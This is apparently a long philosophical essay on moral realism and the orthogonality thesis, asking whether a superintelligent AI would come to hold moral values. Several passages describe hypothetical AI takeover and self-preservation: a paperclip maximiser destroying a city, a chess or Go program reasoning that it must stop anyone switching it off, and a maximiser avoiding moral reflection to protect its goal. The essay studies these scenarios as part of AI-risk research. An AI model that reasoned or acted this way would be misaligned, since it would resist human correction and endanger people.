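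Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is meant to show that a desire can be irrational even if it rests on no false belief, which Hume denied. A follower of Hume could respond by adding a rule that people should treat like cases alike. But Chappell (2021) points out in *Parfit's Ethics* that the man could obey that rule by becoming indifferent to future agony on every day of the week. That would be a bigger mistake, even though his desires would then be consistent.

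Parfit concludes that we all have a reason to want to avoid future agony, whatever we now care about. Theories that base reasons on desires have trouble accounting for this reason. They imply that someone who does not care about his future agony has no reason now to prevent it. They also seem to imply that nobody has a reason to *want* to avoid agony, because they take people's basic wants as given.

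Sobel answers that such a theory can include a principle that a person's future reasons also give him reasons now. When the agony comes, the man will have a reason to make it stop, so he has a reason today to prevent it. Chappell replies that this gives the man a reason to act but no reason to want to avoid the agony. The theory also treats the desire to escape agony as no better founded than an equally strong desire to suffer it, or to count blades of grass.

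Parfit's argument against egoism extends this from a person's own pain to other people's. An egoist thinks it irrational to prefer a small benefit now to a much larger one later, but rational to prefer a small benefit for himself to a much larger one for somebody else. His best explanation for why timing makes no difference is that pain feels just as bad whenever it comes, but it also feels just as bad whoever has it. Parfit thinks the egoist must therefore either extend his concern to other people or admit that he has no reason to care about his own future.

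The paperclip maximiser treats all times and all people alike, because it cares about them only as means. It is therefore not an egoist, and its goal makes no arbitrary exceptions for particular days, such as Tuesdays. To call it irrational, Parfit has to claim directly that suffering matters and paperclips do not. He is willing to do that, but it does not meet Joyce's demand for an account of correct reasoning that a naturalist can accept and that does not assume its conclusion.

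Parfit would reject the demand. He holds that truths about reasons are not natural facts, and that we can explain what "reason" or "ought" means only by using other words of the same kind. He compares these truths with mathematical ones, which scientists accept without expecting to find numbers in space. According to Chappell, Parfit says that neither kind of truth implies anything about what the universe contains. Chappell is unsure that this position is coherent, but thinks the comparison at least makes it less obvious that objective values are objectionable. Joyce can agree that objective values are no stranger than numbers and still ask why we should believe in them, as he did with ghosts.

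### The comparison with reasons for belief

Chappell says that a person who does not care about what matters is open to criticism in much the same way as a person who ignores evidence. Realists can turn this comparison into an argument against Joyce. Suppose a man has studied photographs of the Earth from space but goes on believing that it is flat, because the belief comforts him. He apparently has a reason to change his mind, even if doing so would serve none of his desires. The argument then runs as follows:

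1. The photographs give the man a reason to believe that the Earth is round, whatever he wants.
2. A reason that holds whatever the agent wants is a categorical reason.
3. So there are categorical reasons.
4. So nobody can reject moral reasons just because they would have to be categorical.

Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, since it defends something suspect by pointing out that something respectable has the same feature. It creates a problem for the error theorist, because if he rejects all categorical reasons, he seems to have given up any reason for people to believe his theory.

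The error theorist can reply that the photographs make it very likely that the Earth is round, but that this fact about evidence has no authority over anyone. When we call the photographs a reason, we may mean only that they support the belief by the standards people use for judging beliefs. The gladiators' code gave Celadus reasons in the same weak sense. Most people also have an ordinary reason to follow the evidence, because they want things that true beliefs help them get. Someone who wanted no such things could ignore the photographs, but if he believed the Earth was flat, his belief would still be false.

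The error theorist can answer the charge that the error theory defeats itself. He can say that his premises are true and that his conclusion follows from them without adding that everyone has a categorical reason to accept it, because a theory can be true even if nobody has a reason to believe it.

If claims about evidence are relative to standards, the error theorist has to say that the comforted man has no real reason to change his mind. Some people will find that as hard to accept as the claim that a contented killer has no real reason to stop. The error theorist also faces Finlay's question of why moral claims should not be relative to standards too. Joyce would answer that moral claims are presented as having more authority than that, but realists think the same is true of claims about what we ought to believe.

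Even if the realist won this argument completely, that would show only that *some* reasons are categorical, not that moral reasons are. And while the maximiser can use evidence about steel to pursue its goal, it has no use for moral reasons.

### How a reason can exist and never move anyone

Bernard Williams imagined a man who treats his wife badly and would go on doing so however well he deliberated. We can criticise this man in many ways, including by saying that it would be better if he behaved differently. Williams asked what we would add by saying that he *has a reason* to treat her better. Parfit answers that we would add that her unhappiness counts in favour of his treating her better, whatever he happens to want. This adds nothing only for someone who already thinks that "he has a reason" means "he would be moved if he deliberated well".

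Williams also asked what leverage external reasons would give us over a fanatical Nazi. Parfit thinks this question confuses truth with influence. Even if the wrongness of the Nazis' acts gave no one any leverage over them, the acts were still wrong. Likewise, when we say that somebody has a reason, we are trying to say something true about his situation, and it may be true even if hearing it doesn't move him.

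Suppose a person trapped in a burning building sees that he will die unless he jumps, and concludes that he should jump. Parfit points out that he still has to decide to do it. If he is irrational, he may stay where he is, even though he has every reason to jump. Parfit distinguishes between a consideration's normative force, which is the way it counts in favour of an act, and its motivating force, which is its power to get someone to act. He complains that many philosophers confuse the two, including Mackie, who thought an objective value would have to motivate anyone who knew about it.

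This distinction makes external reasons easier to defend. Mackie's objection that nothing in the universe could have such a pull does not apply to a realist who doesn't claim that reasons have one. She can say that the maximiser has a decisive reason to spare the city, that it will never act on this reason, and that this is a failure of rationality. People who accept external reasons can also disagree about which ones there are. Parfit mentions a man who needs medicine but does not care about his future health. Someone might accept that he has a reason to take it and still doubt that wrongdoers always have a reason to stop.

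But the more firmly a realist separates reasons from motives, the less we can infer from her realism about how any agent will behave. Chappell says that normativity, as Parfit understands it, is causally inert. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI and human values, makes the related point that people break moral laws but cannot break physical ones. It says that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is "a decent chance" that humans and AI will agree about values, but no certainty. To conclude that agents will behave morally, a realist needs further premises about what they will come to believe and how those beliefs will affect their behaviour.

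### The argument that a superintelligence would be moral

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, states what those premises would have to be. There must be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn what it is, and any such agent that has learned it must be compelled to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it holds. Because an agent might be moved by a moral judgement and still act against it, the last requirement is best split in two:

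1. There are moral truths.
2. A capable enough reasoner would find them.
3. Whoever judges an act right is motivated to do it.
4. That motivation prevails over the agent's other motives.

*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, an online essay, defends a version with weaker premises. It assumes that there are moral truths and argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, and therefore true moral beliefs. It also argues that believing an act is wrong is a strong motive for not doing it, and concludes that superintelligent agents are *likely* to be moral.

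The essay concedes that this does not refute the claim that a paperclip maximiser exists somewhere among all possible agents, so its title overstates what the argument shows. A claim about what is likely would still matter a great deal to anyone building a superintelligence. But, as one commenter objected, the premises describe tendencies without specifying how strong they are. Suppose that, given moral truths, a superintelligence has an 80 per cent chance of finding them, an 80 per cent chance of being motivated by them if it does, and an 80 per cent chance that this motive prevails if it has one. Its chance of being moved to act morally in this way is then 51 per cent. If each chance is 50 per cent, the overall chance falls to 12.5 per cent.

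### Whether a capable reasoner would find the moral truths

Parfit's comparison of morality with mathematics helps the realist, because few people doubt that a superintelligence would be good at mathematics. According to Chappell, Parfit thinks some basic moral truths are self-evident, in the sense that anyone who fully understands them is justified in believing them. On this view, we can learn that pain is bad in the same way we learn that 2 + 2 = 4, by understanding the concepts and thinking clearly, without an experiment. A superintelligence should be able to think more clearly than we can.

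A machine that makes mistakes in arithmetic will soon miscalculate the load on a beam or the cost of a shipment. It will find out that it has gone wrong, and correcting the mistake will help it achieve its goal. But if Harman is right that moral facts do not explain anything we observe, a mistake about them need never cause a failed prediction. Parfit thinks that moral truths have no effects, so he cannot say that the machine would discover its moral mistakes through experience. He has to rely on the machine seeing that moral truths are true, and he accepts that people disagree about what is self-evident and sometimes get it wrong. Smith's two philosophers reasoned carefully to opposite conclusions, which suggests that clear thinking may not be enough.

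Dung discusses historical evidence from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for a link between intelligence and moral insight. Very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, although many ordinary Germans did. Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. The pattern is suggestive, but the scientists differed from other Germans in more than intelligence. Many had colleagues and friends abroad, and a number were Jewish and had lost their posts. They had also grown up with ordinary human sympathies that greater intelligence could inform, and a maximiser would have no such sympathies.

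If there are moral truths, a superintelligence might well be better than we are at identifying them. It is harder to say whether knowing them would change how it acts.

### The amoralist and Dung's reply

The standard objection to motivational internalism is the amoralist, whom Dung describes as someone who understands moral theory well enough to write ethics papers or give sound moral advice but is completely unmoved by it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Externalists accept that amoralists are possible. They think a professor of ethics could sincerely judge that she ought to keep a promise and have no inclination to keep it, because judging that an act is right doesn't necessarily involve wanting to do it.

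Strong internalists think the connection is necessary, so they have to describe the professor differently. Some say she uses "ought" in what Hare called an inverted-commas sense, to report what other people consider obligatory. Others say she has not really grasped the concept, like a person blind from birth who learns to apply colour words correctly by using an instrument. Both groups deny that she makes genuine moral judgements, but they do not usually deny that someone could know the theory, give the advice and not care.

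Dung argues that this undermines the case for a moral superintelligence. On his reading, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement and does not predict what happens inside a mind that has learned a lot of ethics. A superintelligence might announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists can accept this possibility as long as they deny that the machine was making a sincere moral judgement, but that denial would not protect anyone.

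The reply shows that "finding the moral truths" is ambiguous in the argument. If it means being able to say correctly which acts are right, a superintelligence would plausibly find them, but finding them need not motivate it. If it means making sincere moral judgements, and such judgements always involve motivation, then finding them would motivate it. But then we can't assume that intelligence is enough to find them, since a machine would also need the right motivation to count as having found them.

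A realist might object that the machine would then fail to grasp something true, although we supposed that it was cleverer than any human. This is a fair objection if superintelligence includes understanding everything. But to predict what the machine does, we need to know whether its ignorance would hinder it. A colour-blind fruit buyer with a good light meter can sort tomatoes as well as anyone. Similarly, a machine that knows exactly which acts people call wrong, and which facts about those acts lead people to say so, can plan around human morality without making any moral judgements itself.

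### Internalism as a demand of rationality

Dung's reply depends on the strong version of internalism, on which an unmoved agent cannot be making a moral judgement. Many internalists hold the weaker view that a person who judges that she ought to do something will be motivated to do it *if she is practically rational*. Similarly, Parfit accepts that people can fail to be moved by their beliefs about reasons, but holds that to be fully practically rational, we must be motivated by them. On this weaker version, the unmoved professor makes a genuine moral judgement but is irrational because it doesn't move her.

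These internalists allow that the machine might make a moral judgement, so saying that it would not count as making one does not answer them. Dung instead replies that a superintelligence might not meet their condition of practical rationality, because it could be very good at reaching its goals without being practically rational in their sense.

A critic could ask why such a capable machine would fail to do what it thinks it should. People who often fail in this way are usually bad at getting things done. A paperclip-making machine with the same weakness would make fewer paperclips, so we might expect training or self-improvement to remove it. If the same change also made the machine act on its moral judgements, then capability would bring moral motivation with it.

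Whether knowing what is right would move a capable machine depends on how the machine makes decisions. Suppose it first forms a view about what it has most reason to do, all things considered, and then acts on that view. A moral judgement that shaped this view would move it. A different machine might predict how many paperclips each plan would produce and carry out the plan with the highest number. This machine never forms a view about what it has most reason to do, so it never fails to act on one. Its actions match its plans perfectly. Better self-control would make it more reliable at producing paperclips but would not change how it treats the city.

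Internalists who treat the link as a demand of rationality can say that the second machine is irrational because it does not ask the question, and they may be correct if Parfit is right about reasons. But the machine could be irrational in this sense and still work very well. Dung's first reply therefore fails against these internalists, but their view still does not show that the machine would be moved, because agents can fail to meet a demand of rationality.

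If Nagel is right that recognising a reason can produce a new desire, a machine could come to care about the city just by recognising a reason to spare it. Parfit agrees, but notes that Nagel also accepted that someone can believe he has a reason to act without being moved by it, sometimes with no explanation. Their view therefore shows at most that moral knowledge could move the machine.

Externalists can also expect some moral knowledge to lead to action, as long as something else supplies the motive. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) notes that an externalist can believe that an AI commits itself to a course of action on the basis of its moral judgements, even though the judgements do not motivate it by themselves. A machine designed to want to do whatever is right would act on what it learned. Its good behaviour would come from the goal its designers chose, and the maximiser, which was given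 a different goal, would behave no better for knowing the same truths.

### Whether the moral motive would prevail

The online essay offers two ways to connect moral belief with action. The stronger claim is that an ideally rational agent has a decisive reason not to adopt a final goal it judges wrong. Being ideally rational requires more than being good at planning. The weaker claim is that a sufficiently rational agent has some motivation not to do what it judges wrong, though other motives may outweigh this. The essay acknowledges that the weaker claim does not guarantee that even a perfectly rational agent will be moral.

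Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether people in the far future, with superintelligent advisers, would come to share correct moral views and act on them. It distinguishes two ways of wanting to do good. One person may want to help the poor and believe that this is best, but would keep helping them even if she learned that something else was better. Another may want to do whatever is best, and change her plans when she learns more. New moral knowledge can redirect an agent that wants to do whatever is best, but may not affect one that only wants a particular outcome, such as helping the poor.

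Forethought argues that people are more likely to agree about morality if realism is true, but less likely to be motivated by what they agree on. If moral truth does not depend on what people want, it may be strange and demanding. On externalist views, people could learn the truth and not care. On internalist views, they might prefer not to learn it, because they foresee that it would move them to act against their own interests. Some people avoid hearing how much they ought to give to charity, perhaps for a similar reason.

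A paperclip maximiser that expected moral knowledge to weaken its desire for paperclips would have reason to avoid that knowledge in order to protect its goal. It could study what humans say about ethics while avoiding any reflection that might produce a sincere conviction. This would work only if it could tell in advance which thoughts threatened its goal. A moral realist might hope that a mind intelligent enough to recognise the threat would already have seen the moral truth.

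As Häggström admits, defenders of the orthogonality thesis should not rely too heavily on goal preservation here. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors once asked him why such an intelligent machine could not see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips, and switch. Häggström answered that a machine that switched must have had a more complicated final goal all along, such as making paperclips until it found something worthier. He now sees some circularity in this answer, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal of making paperclips, which someone who accepts all the realist's premises denies. If recognising a moral truth can change a final goal directly, the machine will not first calculate how many paperclips it would lose by changing.

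The standard argument for goal preservation shows what a maximiser would choose if it compared the options by its present goal, but it does not show that an agent's goals can change only through such a choice. People sometimes come to care about things without deciding to, and a machine built somewhat like us might do the same. We would still need evidence that moral truths, rather than accidents of its construction, had changed its goals.

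### What philosophers believe

Many philosophers accept the premises about realism and motivation. Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, the largest survey of professional philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 26 per cent towards anti-realism. They were more divided on moral motivation, with about 41 per cent for internalism and 45 per cent for externalism. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* shows internalism slightly ahead among all 1,429 philosophers who answered that question, with 41 per cent for internalism, 39 per cent for externalism and 12 per cent undecided.

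The 65 per cent of metaethicists who are realists and the 41 per cent who are internalists could overlap by anything from about 7 per cent of metaethicists, if nearly all the internalists are anti-realists or undecided, to 41 per cent, if every internalist is a realist. The overlap would be about 27 per cent (65 per cent times 41 per cent) if philosophers' answers to the two questions were independent. Dung says it seems clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case the true share is probably lower.

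Even the correct overlap would not be the share of metaethicists who accept the argument for a moral superintelligence, because the survey did not ask whether every capable reasoner could discover the moral truths. The survey's term "internalism" also covers both the strong view that moral judgement always motivates and the weaker view that it motivates rational people, and neither view implies that the moral motive outweighs other motives. The share of philosophers who hold a view is also not the probability that the view is true. But the figures do show that we can't assume experts have settled either question.

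Given this uncertainty, Häggström thinks we should assign the combined premises some probability between zero and one. He concludes that the chance that they are true lowers the risk that a superintelligence will destroy humanity, but does not remove it.

### What the moral truth might require

Moral realism does not guarantee that a superintelligence would discover familiar moral values, although people who hope it would discover morality usually expect something close to their own. *Against Coercion* points out that if there are objective values and an AI is a genuine moral agent, it will follow those values whether or not its designers want it to.

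Häggström takes an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which holds that only the total balance of pleasure over pain matters. A superintelligence that knew this and acted on it would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would replace us.

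A machine that had reasoned correctly and acted rightly would then kill the inhabitants of the city. A realist could say that the inhabitants would have no moral complaint, or could treat the result as evidence that hedonistic utilitarianism is false. Bostrom considers a compromise for people who can still choose the machine's goals. The machine could convert almost all of the accessible universe into hedonium and leave one galaxy, perhaps the Milky Way, for us.

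## Whether intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about skill at prediction and planning, which a machine could have without ever asking whether its goal is worth pursuing. A critic can accept this and reply that such a machine would not be intelligent enough to threaten anyone. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use this reply to object to the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity.

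### Two senses of "intelligence"

They reconstruct the usual argument as follows:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. In the first premise, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. An argument that switches meanings like this is invalid. For example, every bank lends money, and a heron may be standing on a bank, but it does not follow that the heron is standing on something that lends money.

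The obvious way to fix the argument is to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis has to cover agents with every intellectual ability that humans have. Müller and Cannon find this hard to believe because humans can reflect on their goals. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see the activity as pointless and stop.

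If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, it is doubtful that people would lose control. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because its calculations cover only the board. In a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a computer with the goal of playing excellent chess works out that it needs more processors, a supply of electricity and nobody able to switch it off. To reach that conclusion, it has to change what Müller and Cannon call its frame, the range of things it treats as relevant. An adult playing chess with a small child does the same when she decides that it would be nicer to let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can consider its power supply would not also consider whether chess matters.

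Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved Go program. People who fear AI expect the program to think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon say it seems arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts and exclude the third. They conclude that no kind of intelligence is both broad enough to endanger humanity and too narrow for ethical reflection. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly. This is a large concession, because the paperclip maximiser would be just as dangerous if we called its intelligence instrumental.

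### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, since it can think about anything that humans can. He says that how often it would do so is an open question and may depend on its design. But he relies on the usual argument for goal preservation, so he expects reflection to change the goal only in special cases. Dung likewise says that the machine may be able to reconsider its goal yet have no motive to change it.

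This also explains why the line need not be arbitrary. A machine looking for ways to win at Go has a reason to think about its power supply, because it would lose games without power, but it has no such reason to ask whether Go is worth playing. The explanation works only for machines whose thinking follows their goals this closely. A machine that was also curious for its own sake might start thinking about ethics.

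Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", other things being equal. If utility means games won, the claim is false, and a clever program will reject it. If utility means pleasure minus suffering, the program can recognize that the claim is true without being motivated by it.

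The program would almost certainly have some of the thoughts that Müller and Cannon list as out of reach. It would know that world domination involves suppressing people and may make them suffer, since it has to predict how they will resist. It might also agree that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, because inconsistent goals would make it lose games. It may never conclude that it *should* avoid causing suffering, but whether it would be missing a truth depends on whether moral realism is true.

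Müller and Cannon consider a defence much like Dung's, in which a machine has moral insight but no moral motivation. They object that anyone who adopts this defence no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. Their objection depends on reading the thesis as a denial that intelligence has anything to do with the ability to reflect on goals. But Bostrom's thesis is about which final goals an intelligent agent can have, not whether it can reflect on them. Both premises can therefore be about general intelligence, provided that an agent can reflect on an immoral goal and keep it.

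### Railton on learning about people

A capable mind with no moral concern might be possible but hard to produce if moral and intellectual abilities develop together. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests that they have a "root connection". He focuses on the ability to detect ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harms and intentions, and respond to them appropriately. If this ability is part of general intelligence, engineers could not remove it without damaging the rest.

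Railton's argument starts with infants. A baby depends on adults, so she needs to predict what they will do, which requires learning that they have goals and beliefs different from her own. She also has to trust people before she has evidence that they are reliable, because otherwise she could never gather that evidence. In their second year, children try to help strangers finish a task without being offered a reward. At three or four, they resist an authority's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair. Railton reports that a two-year-old child solves problems alone about as well as a chimpanzee of the same age. Humans then pull ahead by working together, sharing what they gain and learning from one another through language.

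The need to predict people explains why a learner would detect what they want, but not why it would respond by helping them. A poker player who reads her opponents well uses the skill to take their money. Railton says an artificial system could model people's states of mind and give their goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. But a system could also model them just as accurately and give their goals no weight.

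Railton's evidence that the two abilities are hard to separate comes partly from psychopathy, a disorder whose features include callousness, impulsiveness and antisocial behaviour. He cites research showing that psychopaths have serious problems with attention, impulse control and foreseeing bad outcomes for themselves and others. These problems make it hard for them to keep to long-term plans. He calls the evidence suggestive, which seems right, because the link between psychopathy and measured intelligence is tiny. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, pooled data on 27,094 people and found a correlation of −0.07, where 0 means no linear relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. If both traits follow a bell curve, about 52 of every 100 people with above-average psychopathy scores have below-average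 intelligence, compared with 50 if the traits were unrelated.

Psychopathy also combines traits that may have opposite effects. Silverio, Lyons and Burton (2023) write in *Dangerously Intelligent* that callous and unemotional people tend to do well in education and careers, while impulsive risk-takers are more likely to commit crimes. Poor impulse control may therefore cause many of the difficulties Railton describes, and the maximiser would be callous but not impulsive.

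It is also unclear whether psychopaths fail to recognise wrongdoing. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined earlier studies and found only a weak relation between psychopathy and abnormal moral judgement. But *Psychopathy and Moral-Dilemma Judgment*, a study of 443 people, measured sensitivity to moral norms and sensitivity to consequences separately and found substantial differences linked to psychopathy, particularly over norms. If Marshall and colleagues are right, many psychopaths can tell what is wrong but are not moved by it, which counts against Railton's claim that detecting and responding go together.

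Railton's better argument is that manipulative people can do well by exploiting others' trust, but a society of them would learn little because nobody could rely on anyone else's reports. Similarly, self-driving cars that share their data will learn to drive safely sooner than cars that each keep it for their own advantage. *Social economic decision-making and psychopathy*, a set of meta-analyses, found that people with more psychopathic traits cooperate less in economic games, though the effect on their winnings depends on the game.

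But cooperators must trust one another, which they can do without goodwill towards anyone else. A thousand copies of the maximiser could share all their data honestly, because they want the same paperclips. Railton hopes superintelligent machines would see that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder". As with Gauthier's bargain, they would see this only while humans had something to contribute.

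Dung notes that Railton's claim would make immoral superintelligences unlikely but not impossible, so it is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis. Even if Railton is right, a machine that learned ethics as children do might also learn its teachers' mistakes. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues, against earlier work by Railton, that moral intuitions can come from sophisticated learning and still be untrustworthy.

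### Whether thinking requires values

Evolution may have tied intelligence to values in animals without the same being true of machines. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* uses the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible consequences are relevant, to argue that the link holds for machines too. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. An agent that tried to examine every possibility before consulting its values would never act. An agent therefore needs something to direct its attention from the start, and in animals values do this, as when a thirsty animal notices water.

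This shows that a thinker needs some values, but they need not be moral ones. Chess programs avoid searching every sequence of moves by judging positions solely on the chance of winning. A paperclip maximiser could similarly learn to notice whatever affects the supply of paperclips.

The essay adds that no agent could eliminate every potential obstacle to its goal, because obstacles range from termites to meteorites and each remedy would create new problems. But an agent can be dangerous without eliminating them all, just as armies conquer cities without planning for meteorites.

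A more promising argument is that animals have many competing values, which keep any single value from dominating their behaviour. For example, a hungry deer stops eating when it hears a twig crack. If flexible intelligence requires competing values, then a capable agent with only one final goal is unlikely, and the maximiser is a poor model of real machines. But an agent could have many final goals and still have no concern for anyone else. The essay traces selfishness and the desire for dominance to natural selection, and warns that AI agents able to copy themselves could evolve values that conflict with human ones.

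### Petersen on goals that need interpreting

So far the maximiser has had a precisely defined goal. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, points out that "maximise paperclips" doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that would snap if anyone used them. Above all, it doesn't specify whether an object is still a paperclip if nobody can ever use it because all the paper and people have been turned into paperclips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

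Petersen uses the name "Hume's dilemma" for the difficulty of explaining how a machine could revise its final goal by reasoning. If the machine changes the goal for a reason, the reason seems to appeal to some deeper standard, which was its real final goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and it has learned nothing. Petersen's answer is that coherence among beliefs and desires can guide the change without itself being a goal. Suppose a woman wants a good holiday but has no clear idea of what that means. She thinks about her budget, her bad knee and how much she enjoyed a week by a lake, and books a cottage. She has found a means to her goal and also made the goal more definite, and there may be no sharp line between the two.

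Petersen then argues from coherence to ethics:

1. A machine with a complex final goal has to work out what the goal is by making its beliefs and desires cohere.
2. Its goals must cohere with those of its future selves, who could otherwise undo its plans.
3. Software can copy and divide itself, so there is no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant.
4. The machine is related to its designers as its descendants are related to it, so its goals should cohere with theirs too.
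5. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and those of other people.
6. Making everyone's goals cohere is ethical reasoning, or something very close to it.

He supports the second step with Street's version of the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Street's character, Hortense, books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and want to cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. She seems more like two agents in conflict than one agent with an odd preference.

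If all six steps are right, the maximiser will ask why people wanted paperclips, conclude that they wanted useful ones, and spare the city. The fourth step is the least convincing. The machine has a reason to make its descendants share its goal, because they will carry on its work. Its designers' wishes are good evidence of what they meant by "paperclip", but this matters to the machine only if it wants to do what they meant. Similarly, people who know that natural selection favoured human desires that led to children still use contraception. The arguments that rely on the lack of a sharp line are also weak, since red shades gradually into orange but a ripe tomato is still red.

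Petersen acknowledges other gaps. If engineers specified a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, leaving nothing to interpret, he says "we would still be in serious trouble". He estimates the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, partly because the argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. Six independent claims, each 82 per cent likely, would have about a 30 per cent chance of all being true. In *Machines learning values* (2020), he still says it is unclear how an intelligent system could learn its final values.

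### What human changes of heart show

Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that humans who reflect on their goals sometimes revise them and act on the new ones. Petersen gives the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who comes to value warmth and company over money.

Scrooge may have discovered something he already wanted. Dickens supports this reading, since the ghosts remind Scrooge that he was once a lonely boy who loved his sister. Or he may always have wanted to be happy and only now worked out what that involves, as Petersen's view of coherence would suggest. Fear may also have changed him, since the last ghost shows him his own grave. Hume's followers can accept all three explanations. They would struggle to explain his change only if reasoning had given him a final goal unsupported by anything he already cared about.

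Häggström treats most changes in people's goals as discoveries or as the result of outside influence. He thinks people lack clear insight into their final goals, if they have any, so they try one aim after another until something suits them. A machine that knew its goal would not need to search. He thinks its single-mindedness would be a sign of resolve, not stupidity, and compares the machine to a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison is imperfect because many addicts wish they did not want the drug, while the machine would have no such conflict.

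To tell whether someone has revised a final goal or discovered one he already had, we need evidence from before the change, because whatever he comes to want, we can say that he wanted it all along. A whaling captain, for example, might give up whaling after reading that harpooned whales may suffer for hours. If he always went below deck during the kill, it probably bothered him already. If he used to watch cheerfully, he may still have cared about pain in people and dogs without realising that whales felt it. His final goal would then be the same, and only his beliefs would have changed. A clear case of revision would need someone with no earlier concern for the reasoning to start from, and people who grew up among other people nearly always have one.

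Human examples therefore don't settle whether reasoning alone can create a final goal. They also don't show that reflection leads towards morality, since some people reason their way into fanaticism. If people who change their hearts are discovering values they already held, the maximiser has no such values to discover. If they are instead filling in vague goals, the maximiser could become moral in the same way only if its own goal were vague enough for moral values to fill in. Even if reasoning can replace a final goal, we would still need a reason to expect the new goal to be moral.

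### Where a changing goal might settle

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures an agent's final goal as a point that can move through the space of possible goals, and asks where it could come to rest. The orthogonality thesis implies that it could settle almost anywhere. If moral truth motivates every sufficiently intelligent agent, the goal can settle in only one place. A third possibility is that there may be a limited number of resting points, each of which attracts goals that start close enough to it. Designers would then have less freedom to choose a machine's final goal, but they would still have to give it an initial goal near a good resting point.

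Of the arguments here, only Müller and Cannon's could rule out a capable agent with immoral goals, and it fails unless reflection supplies a motive to change those goals. Railton and Petersen at most show that such agents are less likely, by giving reasons to expect that many machines would settle on decent goals. The case for value-laden intelligence counts more against agents with a single fixed goal than against immoral ones. How much less likely immoral agents become depends on how engineers build and train the machines, which we cannot learn by analysing the word "intelligence".

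## What trained AI systems show about capability and values

Researchers can measure what current AI systems prefer and do, including systems that plan, write software and answer ethical questions. A single capable system with bad values would show that its level of capability does not guarantee good ones. But no measurement of current systems can show that every possible reasoner would reach the same moral conclusions. A few companies build most of the leading systems, using similar methods and similar text, so agreement among them is weak evidence about a paperclip maximiser that never learned from human writing.

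Someone who expects moral convergence can also reply that a badly behaved system is not yet capable enough, or is not reasoning correctly. The first reply becomes harder to believe each time a more capable system misbehaves. The second depends on what counts as correct reasoning, which no experiment on AI systems can settle.

### Moral views learned from people

Most of the systems in these studies are large language models. Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it, often by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful and harmless. A model may therefore condemn murder because the people who wrote its training text mostly did, and because its developers rewarded it for doing so. Several models may agree that murder is wrong because they learned from much the same text, rather than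 because each reached that conclusion independently.

Models trained only on old text show how much a model's views depend on its training text. The classical Chinese model in *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social hierarchy. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a model with 107 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stereotype common in hostile writing at the time. A model with 349 million parameters imitated a demographic study and made up the statistics. The prompt invited prejudice, though, and when given a neutral opening, the larger model wrote only a birth notice. Both models are also too small to reason much, so they don't show how reasoning might change the views a model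 starts with.

Post-training seems to have a separate effect on models' values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that the same human value profile is the closest match for most leading models, and that this profile lies at the socially approved extreme, not near the human average. We would expect this if developers rewarded models for making a good impression.

### Skill at almost any reward

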